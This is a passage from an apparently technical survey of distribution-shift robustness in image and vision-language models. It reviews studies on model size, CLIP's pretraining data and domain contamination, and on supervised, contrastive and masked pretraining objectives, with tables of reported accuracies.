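In the collection of Taori and colleagues, EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), a very large network trained partly on 300 million images belonging to Google, had an effective robustness of 1.1 points on ImageNet-V2. A ResNet-101, a much smaller network trained on the same 300 million images, had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. However, EfficientNet-L2 also used self-training, in which a network learns from labels that an earlier network has predicted, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from that of self-training. The advantage was also small. It reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNet-V2 from 8.6 points to 7.5.

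In 2021, Hieu Pham and colleagues presented BASIC, a CLIP-like model for which they enlarged the network, the dataset and the training batch (the number of image-caption pairs contrasted at once). BASIC was much more accurate than CLIP on ImageNet and on the usual shifted sets, but because all three changed together, its lead doesn't show how much the larger network helped by itself. Isolating the effect of size would require comparing small and large networks on the same data with the same batch size, then repeating the comparison with more data, since a large network may need a large dataset to benefit from its extra weights.

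### Using several in-distribution tests

Effective robustness is meant to remove the influence of ID accuracy, which is usually measured on a single test set. That is reasonable when every model has trained on ImageNet. But if one model has trained on ImageNet and another on captioned images from the web, the ImageNet test set is in-distribution only for the first. Zhouxing Shi and colleagues raised this objection in 2023 and proposed controlling for accuracy on several test sets that together cover the training data of all the models.

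Suppose that classifiers trained on ImageNet follow the line logit(OOD) = logit(ImageNet) − 1. A web-trained model scores 65% on ImageNet and 55% under shift. The line predicts 40.6%, so the model seems to have an effective robustness of 14.4 points. Now add a second test made of web images, on which this model scores 70%, and suppose that the fit to both tests is

logit(predicted OOD accuracy) = ½ logit(a₁) + ½ logit(a₂) − ½,

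where a₁ is accuracy on ImageNet and a₂ accuracy on the web images. The prediction for the web-trained model rises to 55.8%, and its effective robustness drops to −0.8 points. If the ImageNet classifiers' logits are always one lower on the web test than on ImageNet, the new formula gives them the same predictions as the old one.

Fitting such a formula requires baseline models with different training data. The two accuracies rise and fall together among the ImageNet classifiers in this example, so we couldn't tell how much weight each deserves. When Shi and colleagues applied their version to real models, the advantage of CLIP-like models shrank.

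The user still gets the 55% after this correction, but the explanation becomes good performance on a wider range of familiar images rather than an unusual ability to cope with unfamiliar ones. The objection also matters less when comparing models of different sizes within one family, provided they were all trained on the same data.

### Vision-language models in several sizes

Vision-language models answer written questions about pictures, and developers often release them in several sizes. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) compared sizes within three model families. They kept the questions the same and distorted the pictures in 133 ways, using 42 kinds of distortion at three strengths each, plus seven simple changes such as turning the picture upside down.

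Their measure of average loss is relative to how much a model benefits from seeing the picture at all. Multiplying it by that benefit converts it to percentage points, which are shown in the middle two columns below. The results cover 869 questions from MMBench, a test on which models depend heavily on the picture.

| Model | Undistorted | Distorted (average) | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
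| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion weights | 88.4% | 86.5% | 1.9 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 90.2% | 87.7% | 2.5 | 30.2 |
| Qwen3-VL, 30 billion | 90.7% | 89.0% | 1.7 | 29.4 |
| InternVL3.5, 4 billion | 86.3% | 82.8% | 3.5 | 30.5 |
| InternVL3.5, 8 billion | 89.1% | 85.8% | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| InternVL3.5, 14 billion | 86.6% | 83.9% | 2.7 | 29.4 |
| Molmo2, 4 billion | 88.5% | 86.1% | 2.4 | 33.1 |
| Molmo2, 8 billion | 88.4% | 86.3% | 2.1 | 33.9 |

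In each family, the largest model was more accurate on distorted pictures than the smallest, though InternVL3.5 did best at the middle size. The largest model's average drop in accuracy was also 0.2 to 0.8 points smaller. With 869 questions, an accuracy near 88% is uncertain by about two points either way, so the smaller of these differences could easily be chance. The worst single distortion lowered accuracy by at least 26 points for models of every size.

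Model family mattered as much as size. Gemma 3, with 12 billion weights, averaged about 82.5% on the distorted pictures, four points below the Qwen model with a third as many weights. Saxena and colleagues conclude that the number of weights does not determine robustness.

On MMMU-Pro, a harder test of expert knowledge, the larger Qwen models lost more accuracy when the pictures were distorted. The average loss rose from −0.5 points for the smallest model (which did slightly better with distorted pictures) to 0.5 and then 2.1 for the largest. The smallest and largest models scored about the same without any picture, at 24.4% and 23.7%, but 31.5% and 40.7% with an undistorted one. The largest model made more use of the picture, so it had more accuracy to lose when the picture was distorted. It still scored higher on distorted pictures, at 38.6% against 32.0%.

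These results are limited evidence about accuracy in new domains. The distortions are synthetic, and robustness to synthetic shifts has poorly predicted robustness to natural ones. Saxena and colleagues used released models, so the training recipe may differ between sizes. The Qwen model with 30 billion weights activates only about three billion of them at a time, so it needs more storage than the others but not more computation. The comparison also does not measure effective robustness, because it lacks a line fitted to baseline models.

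A second benchmark uses undistorted photographs but does not isolate the effect of model size. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models whether a named object was in a picture. It looked for objects that were incidental to the scene or unusual in form by selecting cases that CLIP and BLIP-2, another image-text model, scored low. On the hard cases, which both CLIP and BLIP-2 flagged, most of the ten models scored 20 to 30 points lower than on ordinary cases.

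None of the ten models is a larger or smaller version of another from the same generation, so the low scores of these models, several of them now old, don't show whether a larger model of the same design would have done better. Two pairs show what can change between generations when size stays about the same. InternVL2.5 and InternVL2 both have eight billion weights, and the newer model did no better on the hard cases (58.5% against 59.1%). Qwen2.5-VL and its predecessor both have seven billion, and the newer model scored 68.7% against 66.8%. GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024 whose size is not public, scored 65.1%.

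### Model size and varied data in fluid dynamics

Zhou, Barati Farimani and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment in *Cross-Domain Pretraining for Steady-State Neural CFD Surrogates* (2026). They trained neural networks to predict the pressure and velocity of air or water around an object, which normally takes a simulation that needs a lot of computation. They pretrained the networks on simulations of cars and wings, then tested them on four datasets not used in pretraining: a simplified car body, submarines, combat aircraft and a passenger plane.

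Because the output is a set of physical quantities, they measured error rather than accuracy:

error = ‖predicted values − true values‖ / ‖true values‖.

The error is an average over four quantities, including surface pressure and velocity in the surrounding flow. A perfect prediction has an error of 0, and predicting zero everywhere gives an error of 1.

To test size, Zhou and colleagues pretrained networks with 9, 32 and 121 million weights on the same six datasets. To test variety, they pretrained networks with 32 million weights on two, four or six datasets. Larger networks and more varied data both generally lowered the error on the new datasets. Without fine-tuning, however, the largest network sometimes did worse, apparently because it had fitted the pretraining simulations too closely. They conclude that more varied data improves predictions more than a larger network does when there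 are no simulations from the new application to train on.

Low error on the pretraining datasets can be misleading. Increasing the network from 32 to 121 million weights lowered the average error on the six pretraining datasets from 0.100 to 0.080, and training the 32-million-weight network six times as long lowered it to 0.071. But either change could raise the error on new datasets, so a smaller network can also overfit if it trains for long enough.

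Their results also help separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. The first two datasets contain about 38,000 simulations, and the next two add only about 2,800, of a simpler car body and a different kind of wing. Adding them lowered the error on two datasets that the networks had not trained on, from 0.408 to 0.394 on detailed cars and from 0.708 to 0.652 on wings. Each network trained for the same number of steps, so the new simulations replaced some of the old ones. These gains are small, and an error of 0.652 is far too high to be useful.

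A few simulations from the new application made much more difference than either change. The 32-million network pretrained on all six datasets had errors between 0.31 and 0.90 on the four new ones. After fine-tuning on eight simulations from each, its errors fell to between 0.09 and 0.33. Zhou and colleagues found that larger networks tended to benefit somewhat more from such examples, though not in every case. There is therefore more reason to choose a large network when a few new simulations are available for fine-tuning.

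The experiment covers only three model sizes and three collections of data, and a new dataset and a million extra weights can't be compared in a common unit. Its networks are also tiny by current standards. The finding about data variety may not carry over to models pretrained on billions of images, where the data are already varied.

### When a larger network fails on minority groups

A larger network can become more accurate on average while getting worse on rare kinds of example. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues studied this in 2020 using overparameterized networks, which have more than enough weights to fit every training example. One task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds when most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. The minority groups are the exceptions, such as waterbirds on land. These groups occur in the training data, so the shift is in how common they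 are, not in where the images come from.

A simplified calculation shows how size can hurt generalization. Suppose the background matches the bird in 950 of 1,000 training photographs. A network that relies on the background classifies those 950 correctly and has to memorize the other 50. The bird's shape is harder to read and gives the right answer for 90% of photographs, whether or not the background matches, so a network that relies on shape has to memorize 100. If a large network tends toward the solution that requires less memorizing, it will rely on the background. On new photographs with the same mix, it will be right about 95% of the time but wrong on nearly all those where the background doesn't match the bird.

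A small network cannot memorize the 50 photographs whose backgrounds suggest the wrong label. If each of them counts 19 times as much in training, together they carry as much weight as the other 950. Predictions based on background are then right for only half of the weighted total, while those based on shape are right for 90%, so the small network does better by learning shape. The same weighting has little effect on a large network that fits every example, because it has almost no errors left to weight.

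Sagawa and colleagues found that the effect depends on how far the majority outnumbers the minority and how informative the misleading cue is compared with the real one. They also found that discarding part of the majority worked where weighting failed. In the example, keeping only 50 of the 950 typical photographs leaves 100 in total. Relying on the background would then require the network to memorize 50 photographs, compared with only 10 if it relied on shape, so training should favor shape even in a large network.

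In a 2021 reply, Alan Pham and colleagues studied ordinary training without weighting, for cases where nobody knows which group each example belongs to. Across several types of network, increasing the size did not hurt accuracy on the worst-performing group and sometimes improved it. Larger pretrained networks consistently did better on the waterbird task. These results are compatible with those of Sagawa and colleagues, who found smaller networks better when training used weighting. Someone who starts from a pretrained network and has no group labels therefore has little reason to choose a smaller one to improve accuracy on minority groups.

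## Which property of the pretraining data matters?

CLIP models lie above the line for ImageNet classifiers mainly because of their training, not their model size. That training differed from ordinary ImageNet training in several ways at once. OpenAI used about 300 times as many images, took them from the web instead of collecting them for 1,000 chosen classes, and trained on captions instead of labels. Some of the web images may be close copies of test images, and many more are drawings and paintings, which are supposed to be unfamiliar to the model in the standard tests. When pretraining data include a kind of image that is supposed to be unseen, researchers call it domain contamination.

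Any of these differences could explain the high accuracy under shift, and each calls for its own experiment.

| Possible explanation | Experiment | Expected result if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | Train on random subsets of one dataset | Effective robustness falls as the subsets shrink |
| Diversity | Vary the classes or sources, with the number of images fixed | More varied data give higher effective robustness |
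| Captions | Train on the same images with captions and with labels | The caption-trained model has higher effective robustness |
| Near-copies | Remove the images most similar to test images | Accuracy on the shifted tests falls sharply |
| Whole domains | Remove every image in the style of the test, and compare with a random sample of the same size | Accuracy falls sharply even with the near-copies already gone |

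More than one explanation can be right. For example, captions might matter only because they let OpenAI use hundreds of millions of images that nobody had labeled.

### The same images with captions and with labels

Testing the effect of captions requires images that have both a caption and a label. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues built such a set for *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022). They traced 463,622 of ImageNet's training photographs back to Flickr and recovered each one's title, description and tags, which include the name of the correct class for 94% of the photographs. They then trained one ResNet-50 image encoder on the captions, as in CLIP, and another on the labels, as an ordinary classifier.

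| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, all images | 31.5% | 24.0% | 10.9% | 2.7% | 9.1% |
| Labels, 30% of images | 29.3% | 23.1% | 10.8% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| Labels, 40% of images | 33.8% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 4.7% | 7.9% |
| Labels, all images | 48.7% | 40.0% | 21.6% | 10.8% | 15.8% |

When all the images were used, training with labels gave much higher accuracy than training with captions. Comparing effective robustness requires models with similar ImageNet accuracy, so we compare the caption-trained model with the label-trained models in the second and third rows, whose ImageNet accuracy is just below and just above its own. Compared with these, captions gave slightly lower accuracy on sketches, slightly higher accuracy on ObjectNet, and about the same accuracy on the other two sets. Starting from OpenAI's pretrained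 text encoder raised ImageNet accuracy to as much as 38.3%, but it did not raise effective robustness either.

These models are weak, and a model that gets only 2.7% of sketches right has little room to show an advantage. But Fang and colleagues found that CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images, had higher effective robustness than ImageNet classifiers at an ImageNet accuracy of only 37.9%, so effective robustness can differ measurably even between models this weak.

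They then tried to get the same result from YFCC without a language model. They took an encoder pretrained on the images alone and fine-tuned it on the 1.69 million images whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class, using that class as the label. The resulting classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP. This experiment still relied on language, because the labels came from the captions, but crude word matching on about 11% of the captions was enough to nearly match CLIP's accuracy.

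The wording of the captions at test time mattered no more than captions in training. In over a hundred trials with different templates and class names, some wordings raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Mixing the model's predictions with random guesses would have had the same effect. For the amount of data, Fang and colleagues rely on the earlier finding that models trained on random subsets of a dataset stay on the same line.

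Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its "more diverse" training distribution. Their experiments support attributing it to the distribution, since replacing ImageNet's photographs with YFCC's changed effective robustness and replacing labels with captions did not. The evidence for diversity is weaker because they did not vary it by itself. YFCC differs from ImageNet in many ways, and any of them could be responsible.

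### Mixing web sources

If diversity were the cause, combining several sources should help. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on captioned images from six sources, each with 5 to 15 million images: LAION and Conceptual Captions (both from web pages), RedCaps (from Reddit), WIT (from Wikipedia), YFCC and Shutterstock.

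No source was best on every test. All six gave the same line on ImageNet-V2. Shutterstock gave the highest accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, and RedCaps gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock did much better than the rest on ImageNet-R. RedCaps, which is mostly photographs, did best on the photographs in ObjectNet but was not among the leaders on the art and cartoons in ImageNet-R. We would expect this pattern if a source helps mainly with the kinds of image it contains.

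Nguyen and colleagues then combined 7.5 million images from YFCC with 7.5 million from LAION. The mixture's line fell between the lines for 15 million images from either source alone, and changing the proportions moved it smoothly from one to the other. Using all 30 million images gave nearly the same line as the smaller mixture. They describe mixing the sources as diluting the robustness of the better one.

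They explain the result with a toy model that extends the one from *Accuracy on the Line*. In the earlier version the classifier was fixed in advance, whereas here it depends on the training data. A vector θ points from one class toward the other in the training data, and θ₁ and θ₂ do the same in the reference test and the shifted test. The signal-to-noise ratios of the tests are ρ₁² and ρ₂². On the probit scale, the models then lie on a line through the point for random guessing, with slope

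[ρ₂ cos(θ₂, θ)] / [ρ₁ cos(θ₁, θ)].

The slope does not depend on the number of training images, because that number multiplies both scaled accuracies by the same factor, which cancels. This would explain why adding more data from the same source rarely moves a model off its line.

Mixing two sources replaces θ with a weighted average of their vectors. Suppose θ₁ and θ₂ have length 1 and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are equal. Source A's vector has a component of 0.8 along θ₁ and 0.8 along θ₂, which gives a slope of 1. Source B's vector has components of 0.8 and 0.4, which give a slope of 0.5. An equal mixture has components of 0.8 and 0.6 and a slope of 0.75. Any other mixture also gives a slope between 0.5 and 1, so in this model a mixture is never more robust than the better of its two sources.

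"Dilution" refers to effective robustness on one test at a time. A model trained on all 30 million images can still be more accurate than one trained on the better 15 million, because the extra data moves it up its line. Since the best source differs from test to test, someone who doesn't know what images to expect may prefer the mixture. Still, the experiment is evidence against the idea that variety is good in itself.

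Nguyen and colleagues recommend selecting data more carefully instead of pooling everything. LAION's creators had already done a version of this by discarding pairs whose image and caption had a CLIP similarity below 0.3. In the toy model, filtering with a more robust model always improves the slope, but never beyond the filter model's own slope. It is still unclear whether this explains LAION's quality, because the proof assumes that CLIP is more robust than a model trained on the unfiltered pages would be, which Nguyen and colleagues did not test.

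### Which properties still matter after fine-tuning

These results are for zero-shot models, but someone who fine-tunes a model on their own photographs needs to know which properties of the pretraining data still matter afterward. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, studied this with iWildCam, the camera-trap dataset on which pretrained networks follow a higher line than networks trained from scratch. They changed one property of the pretraining data at a time, fine-tuned several standard networks on the 129,809 camera-trap photographs, and checked where the line fell. They scored the networks by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each species and averages over species, so rare animals count as much as common ones.

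The amount of data had the largest effect. Shrinking the pretraining set lowered the line, whether the images came from ImageNet or iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants, animals and fungi. Pretraining on 25,000 images, about a fifth of the number used in fine-tuning, still gave a clear gain over training from scratch, but pretraining on 5,000 gave none.

Merging ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 232 broader ones for pretraining lowered the line slightly. Reducing them to 37 had no further effect, but reducing them to 17 lowered it again. Even with only five classes, pretrained networks were well above those trained from scratch.

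The subject matter of the pretraining images mattered surprisingly little. Ramanujan and colleagues pretrained some networks only on ImageNet's animals and others only on its inanimate objects, with about 600,000 images in each group. On a task that required recognizing animals, the networks pretrained on animals scored slightly higher, but both sets of networks had about the same effective robustness. Animals in the background of the object photographs are unlikely to explain this, since only 1.1% of the images in a carefully relabeled sample had both animal and object labels.

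Diversity made no visible difference either. With the total fixed at 60,000 images, using four times as many classes with a quarter as many images in each was no better. Drawing each broad class from 12 narrower ones instead of four also didn't help. These changes are moderate, and Ramanujan and colleagues note that the result cannot hold in the extreme case of one image repeated many times.

Pretraining on fractal images generated by a formula helped much less than pretraining on the same number of photographs, but it was still better than no pretraining. Images from the image generator Stable Diffusion worked as well as photographs in sets of 150,000 and slightly worse in sets of a million. So the pretraining images should look broadly like photographs, but they don't have to show the subjects of the task.

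Ramanujan and colleagues varied only the pretraining set and kept the fine-tuning photographs the same, which may be why quantity mattered in their experiments even though random subsets of a dataset stay on one line. A network pretrained on 5,000 images learns nearly everything from the camera-trap photographs, so it makes sense that it behaves like one trained from scratch. The benefit of more pretraining images levels off. After fine-tuning, CLIP models pretrained on 15 million to 400 million captioned images lay on the same line as networks pretrained on ImageNet's 1.28 million.

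On this task, web-scale pretraining gave no extra effective robustness once the models were fine-tuned. This may be specific to iWildCam. Pretraining does not raise the line on FMoW, and when Ramanujan and colleagues tested shifts between DomainNet's styles, they found separate lines for only some pairs. They do not know what distinguishes the shifts where pretraining helps.

### Removing near-copies, then a whole style

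None of these experiments checked whether the pretraining data contained the test images or others like them. In 2023, Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues started with a version of LAION-400M that had about 200 million images left after exact and near duplicates were removed. They then removed about 12 million more that closely resembled images in ImageNet and its shifted test sets. CLIP models trained on the rest still generalized well, so near-copies could not be the main explanation. Teterwak and colleagues' results for PACS and VLCS support the same conclusion.

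But the earlier study did not remove the whole domain, because removing the pictures most similar to a test set of sketches leaves many other sketches. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) estimated that at least 6.4% of the pruned dataset, or more than 11 million images, still consisted of drawings, paintings and other renditions.

For the new study, they tried to remove every rendition. One of them labeled 19,000 random LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly according to whether fine texture was preserved. They used 13,000 of these to train classifiers to sort the other 200 million images. Because a few missed drawings could spoil the experiment, they accepted a classification as natural or rendition only above a confidence threshold at which 98% of such classifications were correct on held-out examples.

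This produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. The classifiers left almost two thirds of LAION unassigned. Confirmed renditions made up 7.9% of LAION, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's training images. Both figures are lower bounds, and the estimates rise to 13.9% and 1.2% at the classifiers' ordinary thresholds. A CLIP model trained on LAION therefore has millions of renditions to learn from, compared with several thousand for an ImageNet classifier.

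The test sets were also mixed. In a hand-labeled sample of 1,000 images from DomainNet's paintings, 101 were natural images and 104 were ambiguous. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used the same classifiers to make cleaned versions of all the test sets.

They then trained medium-sized CLIP models from scratch on LAION-Natural and on other sets of the same size. One was a random sample of LAION, and in two others they replaced 13 million and 16 million of the natural images with renditions. The table gives average zero-shot accuracy on the cleaned tests, five of natural images and seven of renditions.

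| Training data (about 57 million images each) | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million renditions swapped in | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million renditions swapped in | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on the random sample, but slightly more accurate on natural images. The original rendition tests made the loss look smaller (22.0% against 40.7%), presumably because they included natural images that were easy for a model trained on photographs. With smaller training sets, down to 4 million images, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that the model trained without renditions was about 40% as accurate as the other model on most rendition tests.

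The random sample differs from LAION-Natural in its many ambiguous images as well as its renditions. The swapped datasets are the best control because they contain no ambiguous images, and accuracy still more than doubled with them. But they don't control for which objects the images show. These may differ between the renditions and the photographs, which could explain some of the gain. The labels also reflect one person's judgment, although in a check of 3,000 images, the majority view of three annotators agreed with 93% of the labels.

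In the mixing experiments, adding renditions such as drawings to a fixed set of natural images raised accuracy on renditions far more efficiently than adding more natural images did. Models trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy, so some of what they learned from natural images carried over. The paper's text puts the best ratio of renditions to natural images between 1:3 and 1:1, but a figure caption puts it between 1:1 and 3:1, so only equal numbers fit both ranges.

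### An illusion, or useful coverage?

Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization". There is strong evidence that CLIP's accuracy on drawings and paintings depends on having trained on such images. This evidence is also more specific than the earlier explanation based on diversity, because it identifies which images matter for which test.

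"Illusion" is still too strong a word, for two reasons. The model trained on LAION-Natural scored 17.8% on renditions in tests with about 200 to 1,000 classes, where guessing would score at most about 0.5%. It also kept CLIP's full effective robustness on shifted sets of natural images (ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet). That advantage may also come from coverage, if web photographs show objects in more settings than ImageNet's do, but nobody has tested this by removing those settings from the training data.

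In practice, someone who wants to sort a collection of drawings gets about 40% right instead of 18%, and has no reason to care whether the model is generalizing or remembering the style. The usual definition of OOD accuracy also allows either explanation, since it disregards what the pretraining data included.

Both sides can accept the same measurements, but their disagreement matters when someone uses a score on one domain to predict the score on another. If CLIP does well on sketches because it trained on sketches, there is little reason to expect it to do as well on scans from a new medical instrument, which may be almost absent from the web. In that case, adding images of the missing kind might help, and the mixing experiments suggest that relatively few may be enough.

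Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets, each scored for its distance from ImageNet. The score averages how unusual the images are, as measured by a detector calibrated on ImageNet, and how much probability CLIP gives to the new dataset's class names when ImageNet's names are also options. The fine-tuned model did worse on datasets with higher distance scores (a correlation of −0.756).

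This fits the coverage explanation but is weak evidence for it, because the scores measure distance from ImageNet, not from CLIP's pretraining data. The image part of the scores alone barely correlated with the results (−0.099), while the class-name part alone had a correlation of −0.608. Unfamiliar categories therefore seem to be harder for the model than unfamiliar styles.

Son and colleagues also tried to make CLIP forget domains it had already learned, which takes much less compute than retraining it without them. They trained the image encoder to make DomainNet's images indistinguishable from random noise, while continuing ordinary training on 595,000 captioned images to preserve its other abilities. For comparison, they ran the ordinary training alone.

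| Test | Original CLIP | Ordinary training only | With forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet clipart | 64.3% | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| DomainNet sketches | 57.9% | 57.2% | 45.5% |
| DomainNet photographs | 80.5% | 80.7% | 73.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 32.3% | 31.5% | 30.7% |
| ImageNet | 54.2% | 52.0% | 48.8% |

Compared with ordinary training, forgetting lowered accuracy on DomainNet's sketches by 11.7 points but on ImageNet-Sketch by only 0.8. If forgetting had removed what the model had learned about sketches, accuracy should have fallen on both. Forgetting seems to have suppressed something specific to DomainNet's images, including its photographs, so the altered model is a poor substitute for one that never trained on drawings.

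## Does the pretraining objective matter?

A pretraining objective is the loss that pretraining minimizes. Fang and colleagues found that training on the same photographs with captions or with labels gave about the same effective robustness, but captions and labels both describe the picture in words. Other objectives use images alone, which is called self-supervised learning. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) lists robustness to distribution shift among the properties of encoders trained this way. To check whether the objective causes this robustness, we need to compare encoders that differ in objective but share their data and architecture.

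### Three losses

In supervised classification, the head gives each class k a score sₖ computed from the backbone's features. The cross-entropy loss for an image with label y is

−ln [exp(s_y) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)].

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. Any feature that separates the classes lowers this loss. Once the features separate the classes well, encoding other information about the image lowers the loss little further.

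Contrastive learning starts by making two altered copies, or views, of each image in a batch, for example by cropping at random and changing the colors. If zᵢ and zᵢ′ are the features of the two views of image i, the simplest form of the loss is

−ln [exp(sim(zᵢ, zᵢ′)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ′)/τ)],

where sim is the cosine similarity, τ is a constant and the sum runs over the batch. This is cross-entropy again, but the right answer is now the other view of the same image. CLIP puts the caption's embedding in place of zᵢ′, and also trains on the reverse task of picking the right image for a caption.

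The contrastive loss favors features that capture what an image's two views share and what distinguishes that image from others. The features can omit whatever the alterations change, such as exact color, or, in training with captions, whatever captions seldom mention. The choice of alterations therefore matters a great deal. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier finding that using cropping as the only alteration reduced the accuracy of SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, by 28%. The comparisons below group contrastive learning with related methods such as BYOL, SimSiam and DINO, which bring an image's views together without contrasting them with other images.

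Masked modeling hides part of the input and trains the network to predict it. BERT does this with words. He and colleagues' masked autoencoder (MAE) divides an image into 196 patches and hides 75% of them at random. The encoder processes the 49 visible patches, and a small decoder, which is needed only during pretraining, predicts the pixels of the others. The loss is the mean squared error on the set M of hidden patches:

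(1/|M|) Σ ‖predicted patch − true patch‖².

Masked pretraining rewards features that keep anything useful for filling in the missing parts of an image, including lighting, color and texture as well as the outlines of objects. It may be more similar to view matching than it looks. *A Theoretical Framework for Masked Pretraining (MPT)* (2026) argues that masking implicitly creates pairs of similar inputs, and that reconstruction brings their features together.

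These descriptions suggest two conjectures about robustness, though none of the comparisons below tests either in isolation. An encoder trained with random color changes might cope better with a new camera, and one that keeps texture might do worse on sketches, which have little texture.

### When a misleading cue predicts the label

Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, tested a related conjecture that when two features predict the label equally well, a supervised network may learn only one of them, while a network trained without labels is more likely to learn both. They trained the same architecture on the same images with labels, with three view-matching methods (SimCLR, SimSiam and BYOL), and with autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it. These autoencoders did not use masking, so the results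 provide little evidence about MAE.

In one test, each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. During training, a 0 always came with a car and a 1 with an airplane. At test time the pairing was random, and the model had to identify the object in the photograph. In a second test, the color of a simple shape always predicted the shape during training but not at test time. The other two tests were Camelyon17 (tumor slides from a new hospital) and FMoW (newer satellite images).

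They froze each backbone and trained a linear head on a small labeled sample from the shifted data. The head's accuracy measures what the features contain, but it isn't OOD accuracy, because the head was trained on shifted data. They also report how much more accurate this head was than one trained on source data. Subtracting that gain from the first head's accuracy gives the OOD accuracies in the table. The figures for view matching and reconstruction are averages over several methods.

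| Test | Data used to train the head | Labels | View matching | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car or airplane | Shifted | 51.5% | 86.1% | 79.9% |
| Car or airplane | Source | 50.7% | 51.3% | 50.6% |
| Shape | Shifted | 44.0% | 82.7% | 52.5% |
| Shape | Source | 33.3% | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| Camelyon17 | Shifted | 86.8% | 89.8% | 86.9% |
| Camelyon17 | Source | 79.4% | 81.0% | 55.2% |
| FMoW, worst region | Shifted | 35.6% | 29.6% | 22.8% |
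| FMoW, worst region | Source | 28.7% | 22.3% | 15.5% |

The two artificial tests support the conjecture about features. View matching preserved information about the photograph that supervised training mostly left out. But with a head trained on source data, every method scored at chance. The digit predicted the label perfectly in training, so the head could fit the data without using the photograph, even when the features described it well. View matching's advantage therefore helps only when some labeled examples are available in which the digit does not predict the label.

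The results on real images are mixed. View matching had a small lead on Camelyon17, where results varied by several points between runs, and supervised training led by about six points on FMoW. Shi and colleagues then selected the Camelyon17 training images so that the hospital perfectly predicted the label. View matching's lead grew to 7.5 points when the head was trained on shifted data and 9.3 points when it was trained on source data. After the same change to FMoW, the two methods were about equally accurate.

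Shi and colleagues also conclude that supervised networks are much more sensitive to shift. On FMoW, supervised accuracy fell by 37.7 points from the familiar test to the shifted one, compared with 9.1 points for view matching, even with heads retrained on shifted data. However, these figures imply familiar accuracies of about 73% and 39%. View matching lost less because it started much lower, and the supervised network was still more accurate on the shifted images. Shi and colleagues use the term "effective robustness" for the plain drop in accuracy, without the correction for ID accuracy that Taori and colleagues introduced.

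### Masked pretraining on ImageNet

Kaiming He and colleagues pretrained vision transformers with MAE on ImageNet's training images without labels, then fine-tuned all the weights with labels. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same images with labels from the start. They tested three sizes: ViT-B (86 million weights), ViT-L (304 million) and ViT-H (632 million). The last column of the table shows error on images with synthetic corruptions, relative to AlexNet's error, so lower is better.

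| Model | Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labels only | 82.3% | 27.2% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 45.8 |
| ViT-B | MAE, then labels | 83.6% | 35.9% | 48.3% | 34.5% | 51.7 |
| ViT-L | Labels only | 82.6% | 29.6% | 50.9% | 37.5% | 42.3 |
| ViT-L | MAE, then labels | 85.9% | 57.1% | 59.9% | 45.3% | 41.8 |
| ViT-H | Labels only | 83.1% | 33.1% | 50.3% | 38.0% | 41.3 |
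| ViT-H | MAE, then labels | 86.9% | 68.2% | 64.4% | 49.6% | 33.8 |

Masked pretraining helped the smallest network only on ImageNet and ImageNet-A, but it helped the largest on every test, with gains of 14.1 points on ImageNet-R and 35.1 on ImageNet-A.

Much of this gain may reflect higher accuracy in general. Among good classifiers, each additional point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A, so the 3.8-point gain on ImageNet would predict a gain of about 30 points there. The MAE ViT-B and the label-trained ViT-H have similar ImageNet accuracy (83.6% and 83.1%), and the MAE network did slightly better on ImageNet-A but worse on the other three shifted tests. The MAE network is also much smaller, so this comparison doesn't isolate the objective, but it gives no sign that masking adds robustness beyond what ID accuracy would predict. Masked pretraining seems to have let large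 networks learn more from 1.28 million images, whereas networks trained with labels alone gained little from extra size.

The amount of training also differed. MAE went through the images 1,600 times in pretraining, processing a quarter of each image, and then 50 to 100 times in fine-tuning. The label-trained networks went through them 200 or 300 times.

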